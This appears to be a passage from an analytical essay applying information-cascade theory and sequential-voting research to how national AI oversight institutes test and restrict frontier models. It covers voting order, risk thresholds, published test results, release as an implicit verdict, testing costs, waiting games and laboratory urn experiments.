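Some courts have long had lower-ranking members vote first. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, cite the Talmud's rule that in capital cases the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, began with the side benches, where the lesser judges sat. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention in their 2021 survey, without giving a source, that some US Navy courts still vote in inverse order of seniority.

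The reasons given for the custom have more to do with deference than with information. The Talmud bases it on a verse it interprets as forbidding a judge to contradict the chief judge. US Supreme Court justices also used to vote in ascending order of seniority, reportedly largely to spare junior justices pressure from long-serving colleagues. But they had already discussed the case in descending order of seniority, so the juniors knew the seniors' views before they voted. Voting first may have eased the pressure on the juniors, but it could not have prevented a cascade.

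Ottaviani and Sørensen examine whether the custom is the best possible one. In their model, experts speak in turn to a decision maker, who then weighs everything they revealed. The experts care only about being thought well informed. An expert whose evidence contradicts a strong general belief concludes that her evidence is probably mistaken and that reporting it would make her look incompetent, so she repeats the general belief. When evidence can point only one of two ways, the rule is the same as before, and an expert with accuracy p reveals her evidence only while public belief lies between 1 − p and p.

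Hearing the least accurate expert first can still lose evidence that another order would preserve. In one of their examples, four experts are right about 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3% of the time. Suppose these experts are oversight bodies, and the three weaker ones have alarming results while the strongest has a reassuring one. Together, these results make danger 62.5% likely, so the model should be restricted. If the bodies give their verdicts in order of increasing accuracy, the first two raise the probability of danger to 75%. The third would now restrict the model whatever its tests showed, so its verdict gives no information about its result. The strongest body's reassuring result then lowers the probability to 37.5%, and the decision maker wrongly clears the model. If the strongest body goes third instead, the probability still falls to 37.5%, but the body with 73.5% accuracy can then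 reveal its alarming result, which raises the probability back to 62.5%.

Often, some evidence is lost whatever order the experts speak in. This happens when five or more experts are almost equally accurate, because any two who agree outweigh any one who follows. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that replacing an expert with a better one can make the joint decision worse, even if the decision maker then chooses the best order for the new group.

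Sasaki (2005), in *Signal Qualities, Order of Decisions, and Informational Cascades*, tested both directions with 66 students at Keio University in Japan. In each round, six students guessed which of two states the experimenter had drawn. Each saw one marble whose colour indicated the correct state with a known probability, from 55% for the worst-informed student to 80% for the best-informed. They announced their guesses in turn and earned 200 yen for each correct one.

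When the best-informed student guessed first, 82% of all guesses were correct, against 69% when the worst-informed went first. These figures measure individual accuracy, and the early guessers in the worst-informed-first order had little to go on. That order revealed far more about the marbles the students had seen. All six guesses matched the students' own marbles in 58% of its rounds, compared with 20% when the best-informed student went first. The best-informed-first order also had a higher share of rounds in which all six guesses were wrong and at least one student had ignored a marble pointing the right way (10% against 2%). An observer who combined all six marbles correctly would have been right 85.5% of the time. So the better order depends on whether each body's own verdict matters or whether somebody will weigh the verdicts together afterwards.

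### The best order for a majority vote

Many committees give every vote equal weight, which affects when the best-informed member should vote. Take three bodies that are right 60%, 60% and 90% of the time. If the best one votes last, the other two can outvote it, and the majority is right 79.2% of the time. If it votes first or second, the majority always follows it and is right 90% of the time. With accuracies of 71%, 70% and 70%, however, the best body should not vote first, because the majority is right 71% of the time if it votes first and 78.8% if it votes second.

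Alpern and Chen (2021), in *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, study three voters whose evidence can only point one of two ways. They prove that if the most accurate voter goes second, the majority always chooses the verdict that all three pieces of evidence together make more likely, provided a torn voter follows its own evidence. If the most accurate voter goes first or last, the majority fails to do so for some combinations of accuracies. The order of the other two voters does not matter.

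Their main result concerns evidence that varies in strength. Each juror receives a signal s between −1 and +1 and has an ability a between 0 and 1. If danger and safety are equally likely at the outset, a signal s makes danger (1 + as)/2 likely. A juror's own judgement is then right with probability 1/2 + a/4, which lies between 50% and 75%. The best voting order for three jurors of different ability is always the median first, then the ablest and finally the least able. The proof assumes that

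- both possibilities are equally likely at the outset,
- all jurors know each other's abilities,
- their signals are independent, given the truth,
- each votes for whatever it considers more likely, to get its own vote right, and
- the majority decides.

The abilities do not have to take particular values. Alpern and Chen add that the order is still best when the starting probability is close to one half.

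The table applies their formulas to three oversight bodies that are right 52.5%, 62.5% and 72.5% of the time on their own (abilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9).

| Order of voting, by accuracy | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 62.5%, 72.5%, 52.5% (median, ablest, least able) | 74.2% |
| 72.5%, 62.5%, 52.5% (ablest first) | 72.7% |
| 52.5%, 72.5%, 62.5% | 72.7% |
| 72.5%, 52.5%, 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Simultaneous | 68.6% |
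| 52.5%, 62.5%, 72.5% (least able first) | 68.2% |
| 62.5%, 52.5%, 72.5% | 62.5% |

The most able body should vote second because its evidence is sometimes almost neutral, and it can then follow the first body's vote, which is a reasonable guess. When its evidence strongly contradicts that vote, it votes the other way, and the least able body, voting last, follows it. In the worst order, a weak body votes second and copies the first, so the result is settled before the most able body votes.

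Alpern and Chen also prove that for three jurors of different ability, voting from the ablest down always beats voting from the least able up, the opposite of the Sanhedrin's custom. The two papers' results differ largely because their decision rules differ. Ottaviani and Sørensen's decision maker can give a strong late opinion the weight it deserves, whereas under majority rule the ablest juror has one vote out of three, which affects the verdict only if the other two disagree.

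With varied evidence, a slightly better first body also does much less damage than in the example with 71% and 70%. The second body ignores its own signal entirely only if its ability is at most half that of the first. If the two are equally able, the second follows the first unless its contrary signal is stronger than one half. Some information is still lost, so three bodies that are each right 72.5% of the time reach a correct majority in 79.7% of cases when they decide in sequence and 81.5% when they decide simultaneously.

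Simultaneous voting is at least as reliable as sequential voting whenever each body's ability is at least 6/7 of the next higher one. When each is at least 4/3 of the next lower one, the best sequence is at least as reliable as simultaneous voting. A government with three institutes of similar quality should therefore have them reach their verdicts without hearing each other's, while one with a strong institute and two weak ones may do better by letting each hear the earlier verdicts. Raising a body's ability can also make the majority less reliable if the bodies vote in a bad order. In one example, three bodies with abilities of 0, 0.05 and 0.9 vote in that order, and the majority is right about 62% of the time. If the first body's ability rises to 0.1, the second starts to copy it, so the ablest body's vote no longer matters and the majority is right only 52.5% of the time.

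For larger groups there are only simulations. Alpern and Chen suggest starting with the median juror, moving up to the ablest, and then going down through those below the median. With five jurors whose abilities ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, this order had an estimated reliability of 77.0%, the highest of the orders they tried. Voting from the ablest down reached 75.5%, from the least able up 71.5%, and the worst order 64.2%. In 500 random juries of seven, switching from a random order to theirs improved reliability by about four percentage points on average. They have not proved that their order is always best.

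The main obstacle to using any of these orders for oversight bodies is the assumption that everyone knows how able everyone else is. A body's accuracy is hard to measure, since a dangerous model that nobody has yet misused looks much like a safe one. The US centre has a much smaller budget than the British institute. If that makes its tests less accurate, the US-first order that Washington reportedly requested in 2026 would put the weaker body first, which can be an advantage if a government weighs both verdicts. But budgets are a poor measure of accuracy, and the same order would be just as likely to do harm if the US centre were slightly more accurate.

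### When missing a danger costs more than a false alarm

A body that clears a dangerous model usually does more harm than one that restricts a safe model. Say the first mistake, a miss, does four times as much harm as the second, a needless restriction. If the probability of danger is q, clearing the model has an expected harm of 4q and restricting it an expected harm of 1 − q. The two are equal at q = 20%, so a body that minimises expected harm restricts the model whenever q is above 20%. Bikhchandani and colleagues included such a threshold in their general 1992 model, as a cost of adopting a behaviour. They proved that where test results can take only a limited number of values, a cascade almost certainly starts eventually.

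Now return to the 10% prior and tests with an accuracy of 70%. All bodies have the same 20% threshold and judge in sequence.

1. A tests the model first. As in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, it restricts the model after an alarming result (20.6%) and clears it after a reassuring one (4.5%), so the others can infer what it found.
2. If A has cleared the model, B starts from 4.5%. Even an alarming result brings B only back to 10%, so B clears the model whatever its tests show. C, D and E face the same situation. One "clear" has started a cascade.
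3. If A has restricted the model, B starts from 20.6%. An alarming result raises this to 37.7% and B restricts the model. A reassuring result lowers it to 10% and B clears the model. B's verdict depends on its own tests, so no cascade has started.
4. If A and B have both restricted it, C starts from 37.7%. A reassuring result lowers this to 20.6%, still above the threshold, so C restricts the model regardless. Two verdicts to restrict have started a cascade.
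5. If A has restricted the model and B has cleared it, the probability is back to 10%, and C is in the position A was in.

In a long sequence, let x be the probability that a dangerous model ends up cleared. A clears it by mistake with probability 0.3. If A does not, B clears it by mistake with probability 0.3, which returns the sequence to the start. So x = 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.3)x, which gives x = 0.3 ÷ 0.79, or 38%. Let y be the probability that a safe model ends up restricted. This takes two false alarms in a row, possibly after some returns to the start, so y = 0.3² + (0.3 × 0.7)y, which gives y = 0.09 ÷ 0.79, or 11%.

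If five bodies give simultaneous verdicts and the majority decides, they clear 16% of dangerous models and restrict 16% of safe ones. Majority rule is again the best use of the five results, because the probability of danger is 20.6% when three of them are alarming, which is high enough to justify restriction, but only 4.5% when two are, which is not.

A thousand models, 100 of them dangerous, make the difference easier to see. The sequence clears 38 dangerous models and needlessly restricts about 103 safe ones. The majority of five simultaneous verdicts clears 16 dangerous models and restricts about 147 safe ones. With a miss costing 4 and a needless restriction 1, the average cost per model is

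sequence: 0.1 × 0.380 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.114 = 0.254

simultaneous: 0.1 × 0.163 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.163 = 0.212

The sequence's error cost is therefore about 20% higher. Its greater length does not explain the difference, because a sequence that also stops at five verdicts and follows the majority clears 37.6% of dangerous models, restricts 12.2% of safe ones and has an error cost of 0.260.

The bodies chose a low threshold because they consider misses especially harmful, yet deciding in sequence more than doubles the misses and reduces needless restrictions. Most of the damage comes from A, which mistakenly clears 30% of the dangerous models, and no later body corrects these errors. Each later body minimises its own expected cost, given what it knows.

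### When the lean reverses

The direction of the lean depends on whether the prior probability of danger is below or above the threshold. If it is below, one "clear" is enough to start a cascade, because an alarming result brings the next body back to the prior, where it still clears the model. If it is above, one "restrict" is enough, because a reassuring result brings the next body back to a prior at which it would restrict anyway.

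A government can move from one side to the other by expecting more danger or by tolerating less of it. Accuracy is 70% throughout the table. A threshold of 8% implies that a miss is 11.5 times as bad as a needless restriction.

| Prior | Threshold | What starts a cascade | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models restricted | Cost of a long sequence | Cost of five simultaneous verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
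| 10% | 20% | one "clear" or two "restrict" | 38% | 11% | 0.254 | 0.212 |
| 30% | 20% | one "restrict" or two "clear" | 11% | 38% | 0.403 | 0.310 |
| 10% | 8% | one "restrict" or two "clear" | 11% | 38% | 0.473 | 0.334 |

The "two" in each row means two more verdicts in that direction than in the other. The costs are comparable only within a row, but sequential verdicts do worse than simultaneous ones in all three. A stricter regime avoids most of the misses but restricts more than a third of the safe models, often because of a single false alarm. Cascades still occur under a stricter regime, but they multiply different mistakes.

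If the prior and the threshold are far enough apart, even the first body is in a cascade. With a 10% prior and a threshold of 25%, an alarming result raises the probability of danger only to 20.6%, so every body with 70% accuracy clears every model. With the same prior and a threshold of 4%, every such body restricts every model, because a reassuring result still leaves a 4.5% probability of danger. Keeping the bodies apart would not help, because their verdicts would be the same whatever they found, and only the test results themselves would be informative.

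Ottaviani and Sørensen show that sequential verdicts can even be better than simultaneous ones in such cases. Suppose the threshold is 25% and a body that is right 80% of the time goes first. If its tests are alarming, the probability of danger rises to 30.8% and it restricts the model. The verdict of a second body, which is right 70% of the time, now depends on its own tests, because a reassuring result would lower the probability to 16% and an alarming one would raise it to 50.9%. Its verdict therefore reveals its evidence, whereas on its own it would have cleared the model either way. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that if the starting probability is far from the threshold, it may be best for a few experts to speak openly first and for the rest to give simultaneous verdicts once opinion is more balanced.

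All these calculations give every body the same threshold, but oversight bodies answer to different governments and need not tolerate the same risk. Different thresholds can be useful. After one "clear" from a body with a 20% threshold, another body with the same threshold would ignore its own tests, but a body with an 8% threshold would restrict the model if its tests were alarming, because the result would raise the probability to 10%. Ottaviani and Sørensen make a similar point about biased experts, that when opinion favours one decision, those strongly opposed to it may be the only ones whose statements are informative. But later bodies have to know how strict the dissenter is, or they can't tell whether it found something alarming or restricts most models.

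## Detailed findings, silence and the cost of testing

In the examples so far, a later body sees only whether the earlier ones restricted or cleared a model. Real bodies may see much more, such as a report with every test result, or much less, such as only the fact that a company has released the model. How much they see affects how easily a cascade starts and whether it ends. It also matters that the examples have assumed that testing costs nothing and that no body can wait for others to go first.

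### When earlier test results are public

In the earlier example, five equally accurate bodies assess an AI model that has an even chance of being dangerous. A and B restrict it after alarming test results. C's results are reassuring, but C also restricts it because the probability of danger is still 70%. If C announces only its verdict, D learns nothing from it and starts from a probability of 84.5%. If C also publishes its test result, D starts from 70%. A reassuring result from D's own tests lowers that to 50%, and D clears the model.

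Publishing test results doesn't help C, which overrules its own tests either way. The bodies after C benefit because they can count every result. With p = 0.7, an average of seven in every ten results are correct, so a long sequence almost certainly reaches the right verdict. The gain is small in a short sequence. The fifth of five bodies is right 83.7% of the time if it sees all the earlier results and 81.9% if it sees only the earlier verdicts.

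Publishing only part of the evidence helps less than publishing all of it. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people who explain a decision often give one or two reasons and leave out much of what they learned from others. When each decider in their model also sees the private evidence of the one immediately before, wrong cascades still form and can last forever. Wrong cascades also remain possible if it takes even a little effort to find out why a predecessor chose as it did, because at some point finding out is no longer worth the effort. Publishing a long assessment therefore helps only if the next body reads it.

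### More grades than "clear" and "restrict"

A body could instead announce how likely it thinks danger is. After A's alarming result, B would announce 84.5% if its own tests were alarming and 50% if they were reassuring, so everyone could infer what B had found. They could do the same for every later body. According to the survey, cascades do not occur when choices respond to every change in the evidence. Banerjee's 1992 model has a cascade despite a continuous range of options, but only because a nearly correct choice in that model is worth nothing, so nobody adjusts a choice slightly when the evidence differs slightly.

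Each announced probability already includes the evidence of earlier bodies, so a later body may count that evidence twice. Suppose the tests of A and B are alarming and C's are reassuring, and the probability of danger given all three results is 70%. A announces 70% and B 84.5%. If C mistakes B's figure for the result of B's tests alone, it counts A's evidence twice, multiplies odds of 7:3 by 49:9, and starts from 92.7%. Its own reassuring result lowers this to 84.5%, which it announces. If D makes the same mistake with all three figures, it believes danger is 98.6% likely before it has tested anything. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Eyster and Rabin in which everyone reasons this way, and late deciders become highly confident in mistaken beliefs. A body can prevent the error by publishing its own test results separately from its overall estimate.

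Governments are more likely to use a few grades than exact probabilities. In the survey's numerical example, "clear" is 0, "restrict" is 1, and any other grades are spaced evenly between them. The harm of a verdict grows with the square of its distance from the right one. A verdict halfway between "clear" and "restrict" therefore does a quarter of the harm of a complete mistake, and each body does best to choose the grade nearest to the probability it assigns to danger.

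With three grades, the middle one might be release to a small group of partners. An alarming result puts A's probability of danger at 70%, and a reassuring result puts it at 30%. Both are nearer to 0.5 than to 0 or 1, so A chooses limited release whatever its tests show, and so does everyone after it. This lowers A's expected harm from 0.30 to 0.25, but nobody learns anything about the model from the verdicts.

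The table gives the results for two to five grades at p = 0.7, assuming a torn body follows its own tests. The lead is how far alarming results must outnumber reassuring ones, or the reverse, for later bodies to start ignoring their own tests. The last column is the root mean square distance between the final verdict and the right one, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Number of grades | Lead that starts a cascade | A long sequence settles on the right extreme | Typical error |
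|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 84.5% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0 (first body already in a cascade) | never | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 92.7% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 4 | 96.7% | 0.18 |

Adding one grade to a plain yes or no makes matters worse, while adding three cuts the typical error by more than half. With five grades, a cascade takes about nine verdicts on average to form, nearly as many as there are national institutes. The number of grades a government needs depends on how good the tests are. At p = 0.51, Bikhchandani and colleagues find that 49 grades do no better than three, because 49% and 51% are both nearest to the middle grade.

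OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would restrict new models to "trusted partners" to comply with government requests, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). A cautious government may well prefer limited release to a ban or an open launch. But if it would have made the same choice after a reassuring test result, another government cannot infer from that choice that American testers found a problem.

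### Evidence strong enough to break a run

Smith and Sørensen (1996) proved in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that wrong herds, in which a run of wrong verdicts lasts forever, can arise if and only if private evidence has bounded strength, meaning that no result can change the odds by more than some fixed factor. The two-valued test used so far is bounded because at p = 0.7 it changes the odds by at most a factor of 7/3 in either direction, so once public belief is far enough from the threshold, no result can bring a body back across it.

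Evidence is unbounded if, for any given limit, a body has some chance of finding evidence stronger than that limit. The survey contrasts two tests that each produce a score s between 0 and 1. In the first, a score is (1/2 + s) ÷ (3/2 − s) times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false, and this ratio never exceeds 3. In the second, the ratio is s ÷ (1 − s), which is 99 at a score of 0.99 and grows without limit as the score approaches 1, so only the second test can overturn any run of verdicts, however long.

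Oversight bodies may find evidence close to the second kind when their specialists try to make a model produce a working attack. With the 10% prior and 20% threshold of the earlier examples, the odds of danger are 1 to 21 after A clears the model, and an ordinary alarming result brings the probability back only to 10%. B restricts the model only if a result is more than 5.25 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. If a working attack is 50 times as likely, the probability rises to 70%, and B restricts the model despite A's verdict.

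Clearances also become more informative when decisive evidence is possible. Suppose each body after A has a 20% chance of producing a working attack if the model is dangerous and no chance if it is safe. A clearance then means that a body looked for an attack and found none, which multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8. Ten such clearances lower the probability of danger from 4.5% to 0.5%. In the earlier examples, the later verdicts in a cascade left it unchanged. If the model is dangerous, five further bodies have a 67% chance of finding an attack and ten have an 89% chance.

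A body that restricts a model after a long run of clearances therefore deserves particular attention, because it knew the earlier verdicts and must have found evidence strong enough to outweigh them. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a finding by Callander and Hörner (2009) that, if some deciders are much better informed than others, a latecomer who sees two choices one way and one the other should sometimes follow the minority, even without knowing the order of the choices. A well-informed first decider would probably have had imitators, so the lone dissenter is more likely to be the one with good evidence.

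However, decisive evidence mostly points toward danger. A working attack can show that a model is dangerous, but no single test can show that it is safe, since another team might succeed where the first failed. One discovery can therefore end a run of mistaken clearances, while a run of mistaken restrictions may continue indefinitely. Governments that consider a missed danger worse than a needless restriction might accept this.

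The theory also concerns what happens eventually, which can take a very long time. Even when a correct herd is certain to form, the average time until it starts can be infinite. According to the survey, Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2018) showed that whether it is infinite depends on how often very strong evidence turns up. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that data cannot distinguish a test that very rarely gives an extremely strong result from one that never does. With about ten institutes, what matters in practice is the chance that one of them finds a working attack before the model's release, which depends on time, skill and access.

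Smith and Sørensen (2000) allowed deciders to have different preferences, and so different thresholds, and found an outcome they call confounded learning. Strict and lenient bodies keep giving different verdicts, so no herd forms, and each body still uses its own evidence. Yet public belief settles at a point where the record of verdicts no longer helps anyone decide, because the mixture of verdicts is about as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one.

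### A public report that makes later verdicts worse

Even if publishing every test result helps, adding a public report slightly more accurate than the bodies' own tests can make later verdicts worse, as an earlier example showed.

A report less accurate than the bodies' own tests can also do harm. Suppose danger and safety are equally likely, each body's tests are right 70% of the time, and the developer publishes a safety report that is right 65% of the time. If the report points to danger, the odds of danger start at 13 to 7. A still follows its own tests. If they are alarming, the odds rise to 13 to 3, and a reassuring result from B brings them back only to 13 to 7, so B restricts the model whatever it finds. The report and one alarming test are enough to start a cascade, though they are weaker evidence than the two alarming tests it would otherwise require. The verdict of a long sequence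 is right 79.3% of the time with the report and 84.5% without it.

At this level of accuracy, any report available from the start lowers the accuracy of a long sequence unless the report is right more than 84.5% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues call the general pattern the principle of countervailing adjustment. Better public information helps each body directly, but it also makes bodies stop using their own evidence sooner, so later bodies can't learn from that evidence. In a model of customer reviews that the survey cites (Le, Subramanian and Berry, 2016), more precise reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely.

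The comparison assumes that bodies follow their own tests when the evidence is evenly balanced. If they choose at random instead, a long sequence is right only 75.3% of the time without a report, and the 65% report improves its accuracy.

### Release as a verdict

One body can influence another without publishing anything. If the first body can block a release, any model that reaches the second body has passed the first one's tests. With the 10% prior and 20% threshold used before, the model's arrival therefore has the same effect as an announced "clear". The probability of danger falls to 4.5%, and an alarming result from the second body's own tests raises it only back to 10%, which is below the threshold, so the second body clears the model whatever it finds. This happens even if the first body keeps its findings secret, because the second body can infer the verdict from the release.

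A model's arrival at the second body is weaker evidence that it is safe if the first body might not have tested it or might not have acted on the result. Let v be the probability that the first body tests a model and blocks it if the result is alarming. If the test raises an alarm for 70% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, a dangerous model reaches the second body with probability 1 − 0.7v and a safe one with probability 1 − 0.3v. The likelihood ratio of an arrival, dangerous to safe, is (1 − 0.7v)/(1 − 0.3v).

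| Probability that the first body tests and blocks (v) | Probability of danger on arrival | After an alarming result from the second body |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 7.8% | 16.5% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 19.9% |
| 0% | 10.0% | 20.6% |

With a 20% threshold, the second body ignores its own tests in all but the last row. This is partly due to the numbers chosen, because an alarming result alone raises the probability only just above 20%, and very little reassurance cancels it. With a 15% threshold, the second body would ignore its tests only when v exceeded about 64%. The effect of a voluntary system therefore depends on both how often the first body would intervene and how close the second body is to its threshold.

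Officially, v is close to zero in the United States. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the executive order of June 2026 disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement. In a comment to CNBC quoted by The Next Web, the White House also denied approving releases. If this describes the whole practice, a British tester can infer almost nothing from receiving an American model.

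The administration has nevertheless stopped models. In June it subjected Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to export controls, which in Forlini's account effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned. A tester abroad would reasonably conclude that Washington sometimes intervenes, but could not say how often. In August the White House planned to show the framework for its reviews only to participating companies. Two foreign institutes could therefore run equally good tests on the same model and reach different verdicts because they guessed differently what an American release meant.

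The June episode also shows why release is a poor substitute for a finding. If a government negotiates changes before it allows a release, the model that arrives abroad differs from the one its testers examined, and its arrival reflects both the first test and a judgement that the changes were good enough. The order of access also matters, because a British body that receives a model before the Americans have finished testing it cannot infer a verdict from its arrival. In October, The Straits Times carried a report that Washington no longer objected to early British access.

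Silence after a release is harder to interpret. If a body normally publishes alarming findings promptly, a month without a publication is mildly reassuring. If it has stopped publishing altogether, its silence is equally likely whether or not its tests were alarming, a likelihood ratio of 1. The US centre has moved from prompt publication towards not publishing. Some critics of its closer ties to the White House worry that its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Other governments that still treat the centre's silence as a clean result would have no evidence for doing so.

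Public records can also mislead by including releases but not refusals. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011) in which people see how many others have adopted something, but not how many have turned it down or how many came before them. No cascade of refusals can start, because nobody sees refusals. With many people, a cascade of adoption almost certainly starts whether or not the thing is any good. Governments that clear AI models openly and refuse them privately would create a similar record. A body that decides late is less likely to be misled if it knows roughly how many others have examined the AI model, because it can count the missing clearances as probable refusals.

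### When testing costs something

Until now each body has run its tests even when they could not change its verdict. Real testing takes specialists weeks, and a body has reason to ask whether it is worth the trouble. Suppose that danger and safety are equally likely again, that p = 0.7, and that A has restricted the AI model. If B simply copies A, B is right 70% of the time. If B tests, three things can happen:

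- B's tests agree with A's and both are right, with probability 0.49. B is right.
- Both are wrong, with probability 0.09. B is wrong.
- They disagree, with probability 0.42. The odds are even, so B is right half the time, whichever verdict it chooses.

If B tests, it is right with probability 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, the same as if it copies A. Any testing cost, however small, therefore leads B to copy A. C knows that B ran no tests, so it faces the same choice, as does every later body. Only A tests, and the five unanimous verdicts are right 70% of the time, against 83.7% for the majority of five bodies that all test and decide simultaneously. The difference in incentives matters more than the difference in information. A body that cannot see the others' verdicts raises its accuracy from 50% to 70% by testing, so it has a good reason to test.

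Testing gains B nothing only because A and B are equally accurate. If B were right 80% of the time, testing would raise its accuracy by ten percentage points, and B would test if that gain were worth more than the tests cost. C, with an accuracy of 70%, would then usually gain nothing from testing, since even a contrary result could not change its verdict.

When testing is costly, later bodies would check restrictions but not clearances, even if they consider a mistaken clearance the worse error. With the 10% prior used earlier, and harms of 4 for a miss and 1 for a needless restriction, A's expected harm is 0.1 × 4 = 0.40 if it clears every model without testing and 0.1 × 0.3 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.39 if it tests. Testing therefore reduces A's expected harm by only 0.01, and if it cost more than that, A would clear every model untested. If A does test and clears the model, B gains nothing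 by testing, because no result would make it restrict. If A restricts the model, testing reduces B's expected harm from 0.79 to 0.49, so B has good reason to test.

These small values include only what a test is worth to the body that runs it. A's result also helps everyone who comes later, but A does not count that benefit when it decides whether to test. Governments that compare only their own costs and benefits will therefore test too little.

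Testing costs also remove the protection that detailed verdicts and decisive evidence would otherwise give. Bikhchandani and colleagues review several models with unlimited evidence or a continuous range of choices, and in all of them a small minimum cost of information stops learning before people reach certainty. In a model by Burguet and Vives (2000), people choose how precise their evidence should be, and they learn the full truth only if the first bit of precision costs practically nothing. As evidence accumulates, one more test is worth less and less, until nobody buys it.

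After A's clearance, for example, a 20% chance of finding a working attack in a dangerous model is worth 0.045 × 0.2 × 4, or about 0.036, to the next body. Each further clearance lowers the probability of danger, and so the value of another search. If a search costs 0.01, the bodies stop searching after six more clearances. A dangerous model has a 26% chance of getting past all six, after which nobody looks for an attack.

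The Straits Times reported an extra £120 million for the British institute, which suggests that testing costs a substantial amount. A large permanent staff makes each additional assessment cheaper, but the weeks it spends on one model are unavailable for another. A small institute with a well-funded ally is the most tempted to copy the ally's verdict, and its finance ministry could reasonably ask why it should pay for results that the ally already has.

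Charging for information about others' choices can have the opposite effect. The survey discusses a model in which people pay to see what their predecessors chose. Early deciders don't find this worth paying for and rely on their own evidence, so their choices are informative to those who look later. Making it somewhat harder to find out what another government concluded may therefore improve the combined judgement, though it would leave the bodies that decide early worse off.

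### Waiting for others to go first

If copying a verdict is less of a burden than testing, each body would prefer another to go first. Suppose two equally accurate bodies, A and B, must assess the same model, and each considers a week's delay one-tenth as bad as running a round of tests. Once one has tested, the other can copy its verdict a week later and be right just as often without running any tests. A would therefore wait if B were certain to test this week, but would test at once if B were certain never to test.

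Without an agreement, neither body can be certain whether the other will test. When neither has an advantage, the stable outcome is that each one tests in any given week with probability 10%. Waiting a week then gives a body a 10% chance of saving the cost of the tests by copying the other. This exactly offsets the loss from the delay, so neither body expects to gain from copying. In 43% of cases, neither has started testing after four weeks, nearly all of the 30 days that the American executive order allows for government access before a release.

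Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise richer models of this problem. In one, by Chamley and Gale (1994), more people receive an opportunity to invest when investing is a good idea. Each would like to see how many others invest before deciding, so they delay for random periods. When few people invest, the rest take it as bad news and may stop investing altogether. People therefore delay too much, and some good investments never happen.

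Oversight bodies could fall into the same pattern if several have alarming findings and each waits for another to restrict the model first. Every week without a restriction would make it look less likely that the others had found anything. Each body might eventually decide that its own result was a false alarm, although together they had enough evidence to act. If the model is already in use, the danger continues while they wait.

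Waiting can also end in a rush of decisions. In a model by Zhang (1997), people know how good their own evidence is but not how good anyone else's is. Those with better evidence gain less by waiting, so the best-informed person acts first, and everyone else follows immediately. The result is a long silence followed by broad agreement based on one person's evidence. If five institutes restricted a model within days of each other in this way, a government could easily mistake one institute's finding for five separate discoveries.

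Finely graded choices make waiting less harmful. In a model by Gul and Lundholm (1995), people choose from a continuous range and decide when to act, and each choice reveals what the person believes. Waiting lowers their payoff. Later people learn from earlier ones, so their choices end up close together, but no cascade forms. Two people also act at nearly the same time, but in larger groups only the last two do. This suggests that oversight institutes that announce probabilities may still waste time waiting for one another, but the rest could still learn from the evidence of those that have announced.

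A fixed order would end the waiting, because each body would know when its turn came. The US-first request of September 2026 would have done this for Washington and London. But if testing takes any money or effort and the second body knows the first one's verdict, a second body that is equally accurate still has no reason to test under a fixed order. A common deadline would also end the waiting, and it would prevent copying if each body had to record its conclusion by that date without knowing the others'.

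## Experiments on people judging in sequence

The calculations so far assume that each body applies Bayes' rule correctly and trusts the others to do the same. Economists have been testing this assumption since the 1990s by having people, usually students, judge in turn, with balls drawn from an urn as their evidence in place of test results. Participants do fall into cascades. On average they hold on to their own evidence longer than they should, but some follow others too readily.

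### The urn experiment

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, designed the experiment that most later ones build on. Urn A held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B held two marked "b" and one marked "a". The experimenters threw a die to choose one urn, without letting the students see which. Six students then took turns in random order. Each looked privately at one ball drawn from the urn, put it back, and announced to the others which urn she thought it was. At the end of the round, everyone who had guessed right received $2, and the rest received nothing. Each group played 15 rounds.

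This is the earlier model with an accuracy of p = 2/3. Two guesses of A make the odds of urn A 4 to 1, so the next student should guess A even if she draws a "b" ball. With these urns, the earlier guesses were lopsided enough in 56 rounds that a student should have ignored her own ball, and a cascade formed in 41 of them. Two matching balls point to the wrong urn one time in five, so some cascades were bound to be wrong. In those, students who drew a ball pointing to the right urn still guessed the wrong one.

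Anderson and Holt knew which ball each student had drawn, so they could distinguish a student who overruled her own evidence from one whose ball agreed with the earlier guesses. But a guess shows which urn a student favours, not how sure she is. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Kariv (2004) later measured people's beliefs as well, and gave them evidence of continuously varying strength instead of one of two kinds of ball.

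### How much weight people give their own evidence

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments. They contain 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*. Weizsäcker grouped people who had the same private evidence and the same earlier guesses in the same experiment. He then counted how often a guess contradicting that evidence would have been correct, rather than testing whether each person had applied Bayes' rule. If it would have been correct more than half the time, people in that situation should have followed the others. The method doesn't assume that earlier participants reasoned well, because the count already includes the effects of their mistakes.

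When participants would have earned more by following the others, most still relied on their own evidence. The average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas a person with correct expectations would do so once the odds exceeded 1 to 1. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker (2008) calculated that participants in these situations earned 53% of the possible payoffs, hardly more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

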